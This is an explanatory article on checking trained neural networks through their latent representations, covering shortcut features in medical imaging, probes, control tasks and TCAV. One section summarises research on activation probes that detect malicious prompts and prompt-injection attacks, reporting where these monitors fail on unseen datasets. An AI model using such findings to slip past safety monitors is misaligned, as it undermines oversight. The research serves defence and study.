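# Post-hoc verification of trained neural networks through their latent representations

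## Trained models, latent representations and intended features

Post-hoc verification means examining a trained neural network to find out whether it reaches its answers on acceptable grounds, since a network can give right answers for wrong reasons. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) describes a study of pneumonia detection at three American hospitals, where researchers found that their model responded to a metal token that technicians place in the corner of a chest X-ray. Each hospital put the token in a slightly different position, so the position helped to predict pneumonia while showing nothing about the lungs. Researchers in this field look for such faults in the numbers that a network computes between its input and its output.

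### Encoder and readout

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the new list on. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the final output closer to the correct labels for a set of examples. In an ordinary network, nobody specifies what the lists produced by the middle layers should mean.

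Splitting a network at any inner layer gives two functions. The *encoder* h turns an input x, such as the pixels of an X-ray, into a vector of numbers z = h(x). The *readout* g turns z into the output, so the whole network computes f(x) = g(h(x)). The vector z is the *latent representation* of x at that layer, and all such vectors lie in the layer's *latent space*. Names for the two functions vary. For example, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) call them the "latent extractor" and "prediction head" in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*.

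The analyst chooses where to cut the network. A later cut puts more of the computation in the encoder and less in the readout. In image classifiers, a common choice is just before the last layer, where the readout is only a weighted sum for each class. At that point, ResNet-50, a standard image network, represents each image as 2,048 numbers. Developers often take a large pre-trained encoder and train a small readout for their own task, so many readouts can share one encoder. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a study of medical imaging models, warns that a fault in the shared representation can then spread to every task built on it.

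*Post-hoc* means that the analyst takes the trained model as it stands, rather than building a model for interpretability from the start. A concept bottleneck model is an example of the second approach. It first predicts a short list of named features (such as "bone spurs present") and then computes its answer from that list alone. These models still need checking after training, because the value predicted for a feature can carry other information. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, using 36,369 knee X-rays and ten features that clinicians use to grade arthritis. They narrowed the bottleneck to one feature at a time and compared the model with a predictor that received the true value of that feature. The predictor's error was between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the feature, while the bottleneck model's error was 0.44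 to 0.50 when both halves were trained together. The bottleneck model did better than the named feature allows, so the value it predicted for that feature must have carried other information about the disease. Most of this advantage disappeared when they trained the two halves separately.

### Why test accuracy leaves the question open

Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy on examples held out at random from the training data. A toy case that can be worked by hand shows what this test can miss.

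Suppose an encoder turns each knee X-ray into z = (z1, z2), where each number is 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the joint space has narrowed, and the second is 1 if the image carries a certain hospital's tag. Assume that a patient has arthritis exactly when the joint has narrowed. Two readouts share this encoder:

- Readout A computes 2z1 + 3z2 − 1.5.
- Readout B computes 2z1 − 1.

A positive score means arthritis. If the tag appears in the collected data exactly when the disease does, only the first two rows of this table occur.

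| z = (z1, z2) | Arthritis | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | no | −1.5 | −1 |
| (1, 1) | yes | 3.5 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | no | 1.5 (wrong) | −1 |
| (1, 0) | yes | 0.5 | 1 |

Both readouts classify the data perfectly. They differ only on (0, 1), a healthy knee with a tag, which only B classifies correctly. Any rule of the form w1z1 + w2z2 + b also classifies the data perfectly if b is negative and w1 + w2 + b is positive. One such rule is 2z2 − 1, which ignores the joint. How a rule classifies a tagged healthy knee depends on the sign of w2 + b, which the data do not constrain. More test images from the same source would not constrain it either, because they would only repeat the same two points.

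Perfect correlation is an extreme assumption, but A still scores 99% if one X-ray in a hundred is a tagged healthy knee. At a hospital that tags every image, A diagnoses arthritis in every patient, and its accuracy falls to the share of patients who have arthritis.

Real knee X-rays offer similar opportunities for shortcuts. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained models to "predict" from them whether patients abstained from beer or refried beans. According to Dartmouth Health, the lead researchers' institution, the accuracy was surprisingly high although the predictions have no medical basis. In related work, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) found that patients and outcomes differed markedly between clinical centres, so a model could use the centre an X-ray came from as a shortcut to predicting the outcome.

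The general name for the problem is *underspecification*. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with similar accuracy on held-out data. They trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, varying only the random seed. All 50 were close to 75.9% accurate on the ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated versions of those images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary images also did little to predict which networks would be most accurate on corrupted ones.

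The same team trained ten copies of a model that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random seed. Two of the copies were almost equally well calibrated on the four camera types used in training but behaved quite differently on a fifth. The experiment shows that the models differed in a way that matters, but not which features were responsible. To identify those, an analyst has to look inside the models or run more specific tests.

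*Shortcut learning* occurs when a model comes to depend on a feature that predicts the label in training but that its makers did not want it to use. Underspecification can cause this, as in the toy case, where accuracy does not distinguish A from B. D'Amour and colleagues separate underspecification from cases where the shortcut raises accuracy. Their example is a skin cancer model that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The surgeon may have known things that the photograph does not show, so the most accurate model on that data has to use the ink, and choosing by accuracy favours the wrong model.

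Testing on data from another source can expose a shortcut when the correlation behind it breaks there, as it would at a hospital that tags everyone. But the correlation may still hold in the new data. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* traced most of its models' performance to shortcuts, and warned that the same ones can be present in both internal and external images. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) points out that in an underspecified setting, a model may also do well on unfamiliar data by accident. Hiding parts of the image is a more direct test, but it has limits too. In *Mask of Truth*, masking gave strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays, but for glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, the accuracy figures gave no evidence of them. A model can also rely on the right region but use the wrong property of it.

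### Intended and spurious features

A *feature* here is a property of the input that someone can name and that can vary, such as the tag on an X-ray. An *intended feature* is one that the people responsible for the model want its output to depend on. A *spurious feature*, or shortcut, predicts the label in the training data, but the output is not meant to depend on it. In the toy case, joint narrowing is an intended feature and the tag is a spurious one.

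Both definitions depend on what people want. The statistical definition avoids this by calling a correlation spurious if it is not causal, but Bell and Wang give an example where that misleads. The brightness of the night and the height of the tide correlate because both depend on the moon. Neither causes the other, yet brightness could still be a serviceable predictor of tides. Bell and Wang also surveyed 287 machine learning papers on spurious correlations and found only 12 that used a causal definition. The objections in the other papers were that a correlation would not generalise to new data (126 papers), was irrelevant to the task (104), could do harm (80) or was not what a human would use (53), with some papers giving several. All four objections apply to the hospital tag, but in harder cases only some of them do.

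Snow often surrounds a shovel in photographs, and people do use such context. Whether snow is an intended feature depends on the model's task. A model that reports whether a shovel is present should not find one in an empty snowfield, but a model that names the activity in a scene may reasonably use the snow. Context can also mislead a model. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) describes an ImageNet classifier that labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". Their analysis traced the error to what looked like dirt and ski pants, and people wear ski pants to clear a driveway.

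A middle position allows snow to raise the score but not to decide the class by itself. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) takes this position, calling a spurious feature harmful if it is enough to trigger the class without the object. A bird feeder is clearly visible in about 15% of ImageNet's training pictures of hummingbirds, and classifiers label pictures of feeders with no hummingbird "hummingbird". Readout A treats the tag as these classifiers treat the feeder. The readout 2z1 + 0.5z2 − 1 also lets the tag shift the score, but it gets all four rows of the table right. That may be tolerable if doctors see only the diagnosis, but if they read the score as a degree of risk, the tag makes a patient look sicker.

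A medically informative feature counts as intended only if it is also available, and means the same thing, when the model is supposed to help. For example, doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube called a chest drain, so a drain on an X-ray is excellent evidence that the patient has, or recently had, a collapsed lung. The drain is a good intended feature for a program that searches an archive for past cases, but it is spurious for one meant to flag new cases, because the patients who most need to be flagged do not have a drain yet. The ink around skin lesions is a similar case.

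A feature can be acceptable for one patient group only. A thin dark line across a bone near the joint can be a fracture in an adult and a normal growth plate in a child. A fracture detector should depend on such a line in adults and discount it in children, unless something else points to a break. The line is therefore neither intended nor spurious in itself, and the definition works only if each intended feature is specified together with the population for which it is intended. An average over all patients would hide misuse of the line in a few children, because correct use in many adults would outweigh it.

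These cases suggest that a list of features is not enough. A usable statement also specifies the task, the patients and the kind of influence allowed. D'Amour and colleagues use the term *contract* for an explicit statement of expected behaviour that a test could prove false. For the toy case, the contract might be "Adding or removing the tag never changes the diagnosis." Readout B satisfies this contract, while readout A violates it for every patient without arthritis.

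In much of the research, whoever was available to label the data decided which features a network was intended to use. Neuhaus and colleagues had one machine learning researcher go through the ImageNet classes and a second person check the findings. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) used votes by five crowdworkers. For one feature that a network uses to recognise the Alpine ibex, a mountain goat, three workers placed it in the mountains behind the animal and two on the animal itself, so the dataset records the feature as spurious. Such a narrow vote is harmless when classifying goats, but a hospital should not let one among crowdworkers settle a diagnostic sign. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a study of prostate cancer prediction, instead uses clinicians' experience where the data leave the choice of model open.

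The people who set the model's task and answer for its mistakes should make this decision. In medicine that means at least the developer and the clinicians who will act on the output, and they may disagree. Bell and Wang cite a proposal that parties with differing interests, including users, should define the tests. They cannot settle the decision by analysing the latent space, because the network would contain the same numbers whichever way they decided.

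### Encoded and relied on

A feature is *encoded* if an analyst can recover it from the latent representation, usually with a probe, a small model trained for that purpose. It is *relied on* if changing it, with the rest held fixed, would change the output. These two properties are easy to confuse. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction for a program that screens résumés, which may represent an applicant's gender but should not base its decision on it.

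In the toy case, readouts A and B share an encoder that encodes the tag in z2, so the tag is available to both, but only A relies on it. Adding a tag to a healthy knee moves A's score from −1.5 to 1.5 and leaves B's at −1. Because z is the same for both, no one can tell from z alone which readout is applied to it.

If a network's output relies on a feature, z must carry some trace of that feature, though a simple probe may not be able to recover it. The readout receives only z, so changing the feature can change the output only by changing z.

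Reliance can also vary from patient to patient. For a narrowed joint, the tag raises A's score from 0.5 to 3.5, but the diagnosis stays the same. A check confined to patients with arthritis would show that the tag never changes A's diagnosis.

Real networks can resemble this pair of readouts. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) examined image classifiers that relied heavily on backgrounds and performed poorly when the usual background was missing. Their latent representations still encoded the object's features well. Retraining only the last layer, on a small set of images in which background and object were uncorrelated, matched or beat the best existing remedies on standard benchmarks. In the toy example, this corresponds to keeping the encoder and replacing A with something closer to B. *Complexity Matters* (2024) found that networks keep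 spurious features in their representations even after they have learned the intended feature well.

Shortcuts in the training data can also affect the encoder, however. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) blended a small digit into the corner of each training image so that it nearly always matched the image's class. They trained networks in which some blocks of layers learned from the marked images and the others from clean ones. No single block accounted for the whole loss of accuracy on clean images. Early layers contributed mainly by encoding the spurious feature, and deep layers mainly by losing useful features, which a new readout cannot recover.

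### The six premises

Verifying a model through its latent representation means making an argument with six premises, which uses the terms *intervention* and *coverage*. An intervention is a deliberate change to an input or a latent representation, made to see how the output responds. Coverage is the share of the influences on the output that a check has examined.

1. **Specification:** the people responsible have stated the intended features.
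2. **Location:** an analyst can locate those features in the latent representation.
3. **Dependence:** interventions show that the output depends on them.
4. **Coverage:** the check has missed no other feature that matters.
5. **Deployment:** the finding holds for the inputs that the model will meet in use.
6. **Translation:** the human names given to vectors correctly describe what those vectors track.

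Together they would support this conclusion: in use, the model's output depends on the intended features and on no other feature that matters.

The argument needs all six premises. If each had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be about 53% if they were independent, and possibly as low as 40% if they were not. The toy case leaves out much of the difficulty because its latent space has only two coordinates, both already named, so location, coverage and translation are given. Each of these takes work to establish in a latent space with 2,048 unnamed coordinates.

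A faulty readout can also satisfy some of the premises. Readout A satisfies the third because, for a patient without a tag, joint narrowing moves its score from −1.5 to 0.5 and changes the diagnosis, as the clinicians want. An analyst who tested only the intended feature would approve the readout, and would find the fault only by testing the tag as well.

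## Whether a feature is present in the representation

Before testing whether a real network relies on the tag, an analyst has to find out whether its latent representation encodes the tag and in what form. The standard tool for this is a probe.

### Fitting a probe

To test whether a network for knee X-rays encodes the hospital's tag, an analyst can proceed as follows:

1. Freeze the network, so that its weights no longer change, and choose a layer.
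2. Run a set of X-rays through the encoder and store each latent representation z with a label y, which is 1 if the image has a tag and 0 if it does not.
3. Train a small classifier on part of this collection to predict y from z.
4. Score the classifier on the rest, which should come from other patients.

A *linear probe* computes

p = σ(w · z + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here p is the estimated probability of a tag, w holds one weight for each coordinate of z, and b is a constant. Training sets w and b so that p is high for tagged images and low for the others. A *nonlinear probe* replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network.

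Researchers report either the probe's accuracy or its *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen tagged image higher than a randomly chosen untagged one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

The weight vector w also gives a concept direction. The probe's output depends on z only through w · z, so moving z along w raises p, while moving it at right angles to w leaves p unchanged. Dividing w by its length gives a unit vector. In the toy case, if all four combinations of joint and tag are equally common, the direction for the tag is (0, 1) and the direction for joint narrowing is (1, 0). Schwalbe (2022) notes in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, a review of more than thirty such methods, that analysts can compare two features by the angle between their directions. They can also measure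 how sensitive the output is to a small step along one of them.

The direction that best predicts a feature can differ from the direction in which the feature moves z. Suppose one coordinate of z equals the tag plus the image's brightness, and another equals the brightness alone. The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first, so its weights point along (1, −1), but adding a tag moves z along (1, 0). An analyst who moved z along the probe's direction to imitate a tag would also lower the brightness coordinate, and might mistake an effect of brightness for an effect of the tag.

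Earlier work looked for features in single neurons. In an image network, a *filter* applies the same weighted sum at every position, which produces a map of where in the image it responds. Network Dissection, introduced by Bau and colleagues in 2017, compares this map with regions that annotators marked as, say, a head or a striped texture. It names the filter after a feature if the map and the marked regions overlap enough. Schwalbe contrasts this with Net2Vec, a 2018 method by Fong and Vedaldi that also uses marked regions but associates each feature with a vector of weights, one for each filter, which it learns much as a linear probe does.

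A small change to the toy case shows how the vector can detect a tag that no single neuron reliably detects. Suppose the encoder produced the sum and difference of the original coordinates, u1 = z1 + z2 and u2 = z1 − z2. A readout could work just as well from these numbers. No threshold on u1 or u2 alone detects the tag correctly in more than three of the four cases, but (u1 − u2)/2 equals the tag exactly. Matching single neurons has the advantage of not requiring a fitted combination, so the analyst need not worry that the fitting produced the result, although a search through thousands of filters can still turn up accidental matches.

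### What a high score can mean

A probe's accuracy depends on the probe as well as on the representation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, pointed out that if a representation preserves all the information in the input, a large enough probe trained on enough data can learn any task from it. The probe's accuracy would then reflect what the probe had learned rather than what the encoder had computed.

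"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" studied ELMo, a language model that gives each word a vector that depends on the rest of the sentence. Its probes predicted the word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. The paper also built a *control task* by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

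| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe predicted random tags almost as accurately as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units lowered that accuracy by 0.1 points and removed much of the probe's capacity to memorise.

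Hewitt and Liang also probed an untrained network that received ELMo's basic word vectors. A linear probe was almost as accurate on this network (96.3%) as on ELMo's second trained layer (96.6%), but its selectivity was lower (20.6 against 31.4). This suggests that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are too unlike the real task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so pure memorising is the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task, although other tests had suggested that this probe was selective. The paper questions the assumption that the representation cannot help a probe predict random labels.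 An encoder may well preserve the identity of each word, and a probe that reads it easily will also do well on the control task.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different score, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations. In one version, this number includes the bits needed to describe the probe, so it is higher when the probe has to memorise a lot.

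A control task works only if the items given random labels recur in the held-out data, as words do. If each X-ray had its own random label, every probe would perform at chance on new images. Giving all X-rays from the same hospital the same random label would be more useful, because a probe could then succeed by recognising the hospital.

However, a probe can have high selectivity even if it reads a correlated feature, because random labels break the link with correlated features as well. A probe that detects the tag by reading joint narrowing would still do much better on the real labels than on random ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore overstates the evidence when it treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the target property.

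The original toy data, which contain only (0, 0) and (1, 1), show how this happens. If the two points are equally common, a linear probe with the usual penalty on large weights gives both coordinates equal weight. It scores perfectly on more data from the same source, but returns a probability of 50% for a tagged healthy knee or an untagged arthritic one. A probe would also score perfectly if the encoder discarded the tag, because it could use the joint alone. To test for the tag, the analyst needs images in which the tag and the disease vary separately.

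When the analyst knows the correlated feature, a more specific control can help. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which latent representations from a language model's written reasoning lead to success when copied into another run. Copies from early positions succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among representations from the same position, which left position as the only useful signal. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUC for one model and 0.263 for the other. For X-rays, shuffling labels within each hospital would similarly control for differences between hospitals.

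### Leaving out a whole dataset

If nobody has identified the correlated feature, the analyst can test the probe on data from a source not used in its training. Fomin (2026) did this in *When Benchmarks Lie* for probes that detect malicious prompts, such as requests for dangerous instructions or commands hidden in an email. Fomin combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious, and compared two ways of testing a linear probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model.

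In ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset contributes prompts to both training and testing, the probe's AUC was 0.996. It fell to 0.912 in *leave-one-dataset-out* testing, where Fomin trained the probe on all datasets but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. For three other language models, the AUC fell from at least 0.998 to between 0.829 and 0.920. The results also varied sharply between models. On one dataset of attacks against AI agents, the probe detected 98.9% of the attacks with Llama and none with the small model Qwen-3.5-2B.

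After Fomin merged two closely related datasets, six of the remaining 17 contained only malicious prompts and five contained only harmless ones. Anything that identified such a dataset, such as the formatting of its emails, also predicted the label, so a classifier could easily use it as a shortcut. A separate classifier identified the source dataset from the raw activations with 89.1% accuracy. Single-label datasets do not fully explain the gap, however, since it was still 12.5 points among datasets with both labels.

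Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each latent representation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, to see which parts of the representation were responsible. Fomin trained a linear probe on the strengths of these directions, then retrained it with each dataset left out in turn. For each direction, Fomin divided each new weight by the original and recorded the smallest ratio. A ratio near 1 means that the direction stays useful whichever dataset is left out. Of the 50 directions with the largest weights, 14 (28%) fell to half their weight or less, or changed sign, when some dataset was left out. The share was 44% on Gemma-3-27B, another language model. These shares ranged from 14% to 56% across the cut-offs that Fomin tried.

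Six of the 14 directions had looked like good signs of an attack because they were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on harmless ones. One of these six kept only 3% of its weight when a particular dataset was missing, but an analyst who checked only how well each direction separated the two classes would have accepted it.

Deleting all 14 directions changed the AUC by 0.1 points on a 100-point scale, and Fomin does not claim that the directions caused the gap. Other directions seem to carry the same information. Leaving out a dataset may also remove the only examples of a certain kind of attack, so unfamiliar attacks, rather than shortcuts, could explain part of the fall. The lower score still better predicts how the probe will do on prompts from a new source. For the knee X-rays, the equivalent test leaves out one hospital at a time.

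### What a low score rules out

A linear probe that performs at chance shows that no weighted sum of the coordinates predicts the feature in that sample. The feature may still be present in a nonlinear form. In the toy case, the property "the tag and the joint disagree" holds only for (0, 1) and (1, 0). If all four combinations are equally common, a trained linear probe returns 50% for every image, but a probe with one small hidden layer can classify all four correctly.

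Hewitt and Liang found a possible case of this in ELMo. They trained probes to identify which other word in the sentence each word depends on grammatically. With settings chosen for selectivity, their simplest probe was 91.0% accurate and a probe with two hidden layers was 92.8%. They concluded that some information about sentence structure was not available to the simpler probe. The evidence is thin because the larger probe was also less selective (3.0 against 7.9), so some of its 1.8-point advantage may have come from memorising.

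How much nonlinear encoding matters depends on the readout. If the readout is a single weighted sum, its score is one of the functions that a linear probe can compute. So if the best linear probe cannot predict the tag better than chance, the model's score cannot either. This holds only on average over the sample. For example, a dark line near a joint could raise a fracture score in adults and lower it in children, and the two effects could cancel. The argument also fails for readouts with hidden layers, which can use information that a linear probe cannot detect.

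A more powerful probe makes a low score more informative but a high score less informative. A sensible compromise is to give the probe the same form as the readout, so that it tests for information that a readout of that form could use.

A low score can also mean that the probe read the wrong part of the representation. A language model computes a separate vector for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Fomin compared probes that read the last token of the user's message with probes that read the last token before the model's answer. On one dataset of harmful requests, the user-message probes were 43% accurate and the pre-answer probes 65%. On a dataset of attacks hidden in emails, the user-message probes were 71% accurate and the pre-answer probes 29%.

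### Race, sex and age in medical images

A probe for the tag gets the same score under readouts A and B because they share an encoder, so the score can't show whether either readout uses the tag. Researchers have had the same problem with real disease models, which may encode a patient's race, sex or age without basing the diagnosis on it.

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) showed in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that X-rays contain information about a patient's race. Networks they trained to predict self-reported race from three collections of chest X-rays, covering about 209,000 patients, reached AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99, including in tests on hospitals that had supplied no training data. Obvious explanations did not account for this accuracy, since body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, the recorded diagnoses at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex,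 disease and body build 0.65. However, these networks were trained to predict race from the start, so we cannot infer from their scores what a disease model encodes.

In *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained a network to detect disease in chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital. They froze the network, removed its last layer and trained a new one to predict race from the same latent representation. The AUC was 0.80 for Asian, 0.86 for Black and 0.84 for White patients. They concluded that disease models are likely to pick up cues to race and use them in their decisions.

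Doctors would have trouble noticing from the images that a model uses demographic information. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, compared a probe with three experienced radiologists on 480 chest X-rays, balanced by race, sex and age. The probe used the representations of CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays and their written reports without disease labels. The probe reached an AUC of 0.92 for sex, 0.94 for recognising patients aged 18 to 40 and 0.78 for recognising Black patients. The radiologists did fairly well on sex but were barely better than guessing on race.

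Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, challenged the step from encoding to use. They worked mainly with CheXpert, a Stanford collection from which they took 127,118 X-rays of 42,884 patients. They applied the same kind of probe to a disease model and to three other frozen encoders, with these AUCs for race:

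| Frozen encoder | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease, all patients | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Trained to detect disease, White patients only | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Trained on ImageNet photographs | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Random weights, no training | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

A probe gave almost the same predictions of race from an encoder that had never been trained on X-rays as from the disease model. The probe's score is therefore no evidence that training on disease taught the network to recognise race. But the comparison does not rule out that the disease model uses race in its predictions, because a readout can use any information in its encoder's output, whether or not training put it there.

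Glocker and colleagues describe the probe as a diagnostic test with 100% sensitivity but unknown specificity. Any feature the readout uses should give a positive result, but a positive result does not show that the readout uses the feature. The 100% sensitivity depends on the probe being able to recover everything the readout can use, which is a reasonable assumption here because both are single layers on the same representation.

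They then looked for race along the directions in which the representations varied most, since the first direction separated healthy from diseased patients. They saw no obvious grouping by race or sex, though statistical tests found some association between race and the disease scores. On a test set balanced for race, age and disease prevalence, the model detected 72% of cases of pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in Black patients and 78% in White patients. They reported no strong evidence that the model used race, but warned that their plots could miss weak effects.

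In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, the same team (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) examined a larger encoder, trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays. They compared groups by sex and race along the three main directions of variation, which also separated patients by disease. Ten of 12 comparisons showed significant differences, compared with four of 12 for the earlier disease model. Classifiers built on the larger encoder also did worse for some groups. For Black patients, performance on pleural effusion was 10.7% to 11.6% below each classifier's average. These classifiers were less accurate overall too, so reliance on race is not the only possible explanation.

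Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 disease models on MIMIC-CXR and compared them, varying the condition, demographic attribute, training method, settings and random seed. They used a linear probe to measure how strongly each model encoded the attribute. They also measured each model's *fairness gap*, the difference between two groups in the rate of the more harmful error. For a disease, that error is a missed diagnosis.

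Models that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger fairness gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age when the task was to recognise an X-ray with no disease, 0.71 for race when it was to recognise pleural effusion, and 0.59 for sex when it was to recognise collapsed lung. Choosing the models that encoded the attribute least also gave smaller gaps on outside datasets than choosing those that had looked fairest on the original data, on average over 42 combinations of dataset, condition and attribute.

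The numbers from these studies are compatible, but the researchers draw different conclusions from them. Banerjee and colleagues treat a high probe score as a sign that a model probably uses race, but Glocker and colleagues show that an encoder with no medical training gets nearly the same score. Yang and colleagues accept that encoding does not imply use, yet conclude that disease models take demographic shortcuts. Their correlations make this more plausible but do not prove it. The settings that strengthened the encoding could have widened the gap between groups in some other way, and gaps can also come from the test data. In CheXpert, for example, the differences between groups in recognising healthy X-rays disappeared when Glocker and colleagues balanced the test set.

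An AUC of 0.78 for race is therefore hard to interpret when an analyst is checking only one model. If two candidate models differ in this AUC, that may be a reason to prefer the one that encodes less information about race. To find out whether a diagnosis depends on race, the analyst has to change the information about race in the representation and observe the output.

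## How sensitive the output is to a concept direction

If moving a latent representation a tiny step along a concept direction raises the score for a diagnosis, the readout is sensitive to that direction at that point. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduces a test based on this idea, called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). It is now among the most widely used ways to check a trained network for a named feature.

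### How TCAV works

An analyst who suspects that an arthritis model uses the hospital's tag would proceed as follows:

1. Collect X-rays that show a tag, and a second set of random X-rays. Neither set has to come from the training data, and Kim and colleagues sometimes used as few as 30 pictures per feature.
2. Fit a linear classifier that separates the latent representations of the two sets, just as for a linear probe. Its weight vector, scaled to length 1, is the concept direction v.
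3. Choose a class, such as arthritis. For each X-ray x in that class, compute the derivative of the class score along v:

   S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [g(z + εv) − g(z)] / ε = ∇g(z) · v

4. Report the share of these X-rays for which S(x) is above zero. This share is the TCAV score.

The gradient ∇g(z) gives how fast the class score rises with each coordinate of z, so S(x) is the rate at which the score rises along v. A TCAV score near 1 means a small step towards the feature raises the class score for nearly every image in the class. A TCAV score near 0 suggests that the feature lowers the class score, and 0.5 suggests that it has no consistent influence.

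Any two sets of images produce a direction, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore refit v many times, typically 500, with different random images each time, and test whether the mean score differs from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant with 30 refits that compares the scores with those of directions separating one random set from another, and requires p to be below 0.01.

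Kim and colleagues found that, in image classifiers, red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras. They also found that images of women raised the score for "apron", although the network had no gender labels. The scores matched the known answer fairly well in a test with captions added to the photographs.

"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" also examined a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 1, the TCAV score was high for a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2. The model was already known to often give grade 1 patients a 2, which the high score might explain. The doctor who advised the research team wanted to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight.

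### The toy case and a false alarm

Readout A computes 2z1 + 3z2 − 1.5 and readout B computes 2z1 − 1, so their gradients are (2, 3) and (2, 0) for every patient. If v is (0, 1), the derivative along v is 3 for A and 0 for B, which is correct because B does not use z2. A's TCAV score is 100% because its derivative is positive for every patient.

B's score is 0%, because a zero derivative counts the same as a negative derivative. In practice, each refit tilts v slightly. A tilt towards the joint makes B's derivative positive and its score 100%, while a tilt the other way makes its score 0%. If both directions are equally common, the scores average about 50% and the significance test correctly finds no significant effect.

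The test fails if every refit tilts the same way. Suppose 87.5% of the tagged patients in the examples have arthritis, but only 12.5% of the untagged ones do. Subtracting the mean representation of the untagged patients from that of the tagged patients gives (0.75, 1), which scales to (0.6, 0.8) at unit length.

| Direction v | Derivative for A | Derivative for B |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 3 | 0 |
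| (0.6, 0.8) | 3.6 | 1.2 |

B's TCAV score for the tag is now 100%, even though its derivative of 1.2 comes entirely from joint narrowing. New examples drawn from the same collection give nearly the same direction each time, so the false alarm is highly statistically significant.

### Directions that mix features

Nicolson and colleagues call a direction *entangled* if it also tracks a second feature. They generated images of coloured, textured shapes and trained a network to recognise combinations such as striped triangles. When colour and shape varied independently, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores for the striped triangle class across several layers. They then trained another network on images in which only triangles were red, and "red" also had a high score for that class.

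Nicolson and colleagues infer that the network probably did not use red, because the class label depends only on texture and shape and the network recognised all 2,374 test images with striped triangles. But red always indicates a triangle in these images, so a network could use red to raise the score without making mistakes. Part of the apparent false alarm may therefore reflect real sensitivity to red.

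Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) provide cleaner evidence in *ICON decomposition*. They trained a skin cancer classifier on images without a particular artifact, the view through a microscope lens, so it could not learn the artifact as a shortcut. They then added the artifact to test images, varying its correlation with melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. Two scores based on concept directions stayed high at every correlation. In a test with a timestamp, also absent from training, the standard direction assigned it between 0.5% and 11% of the importance, depending on the test set.

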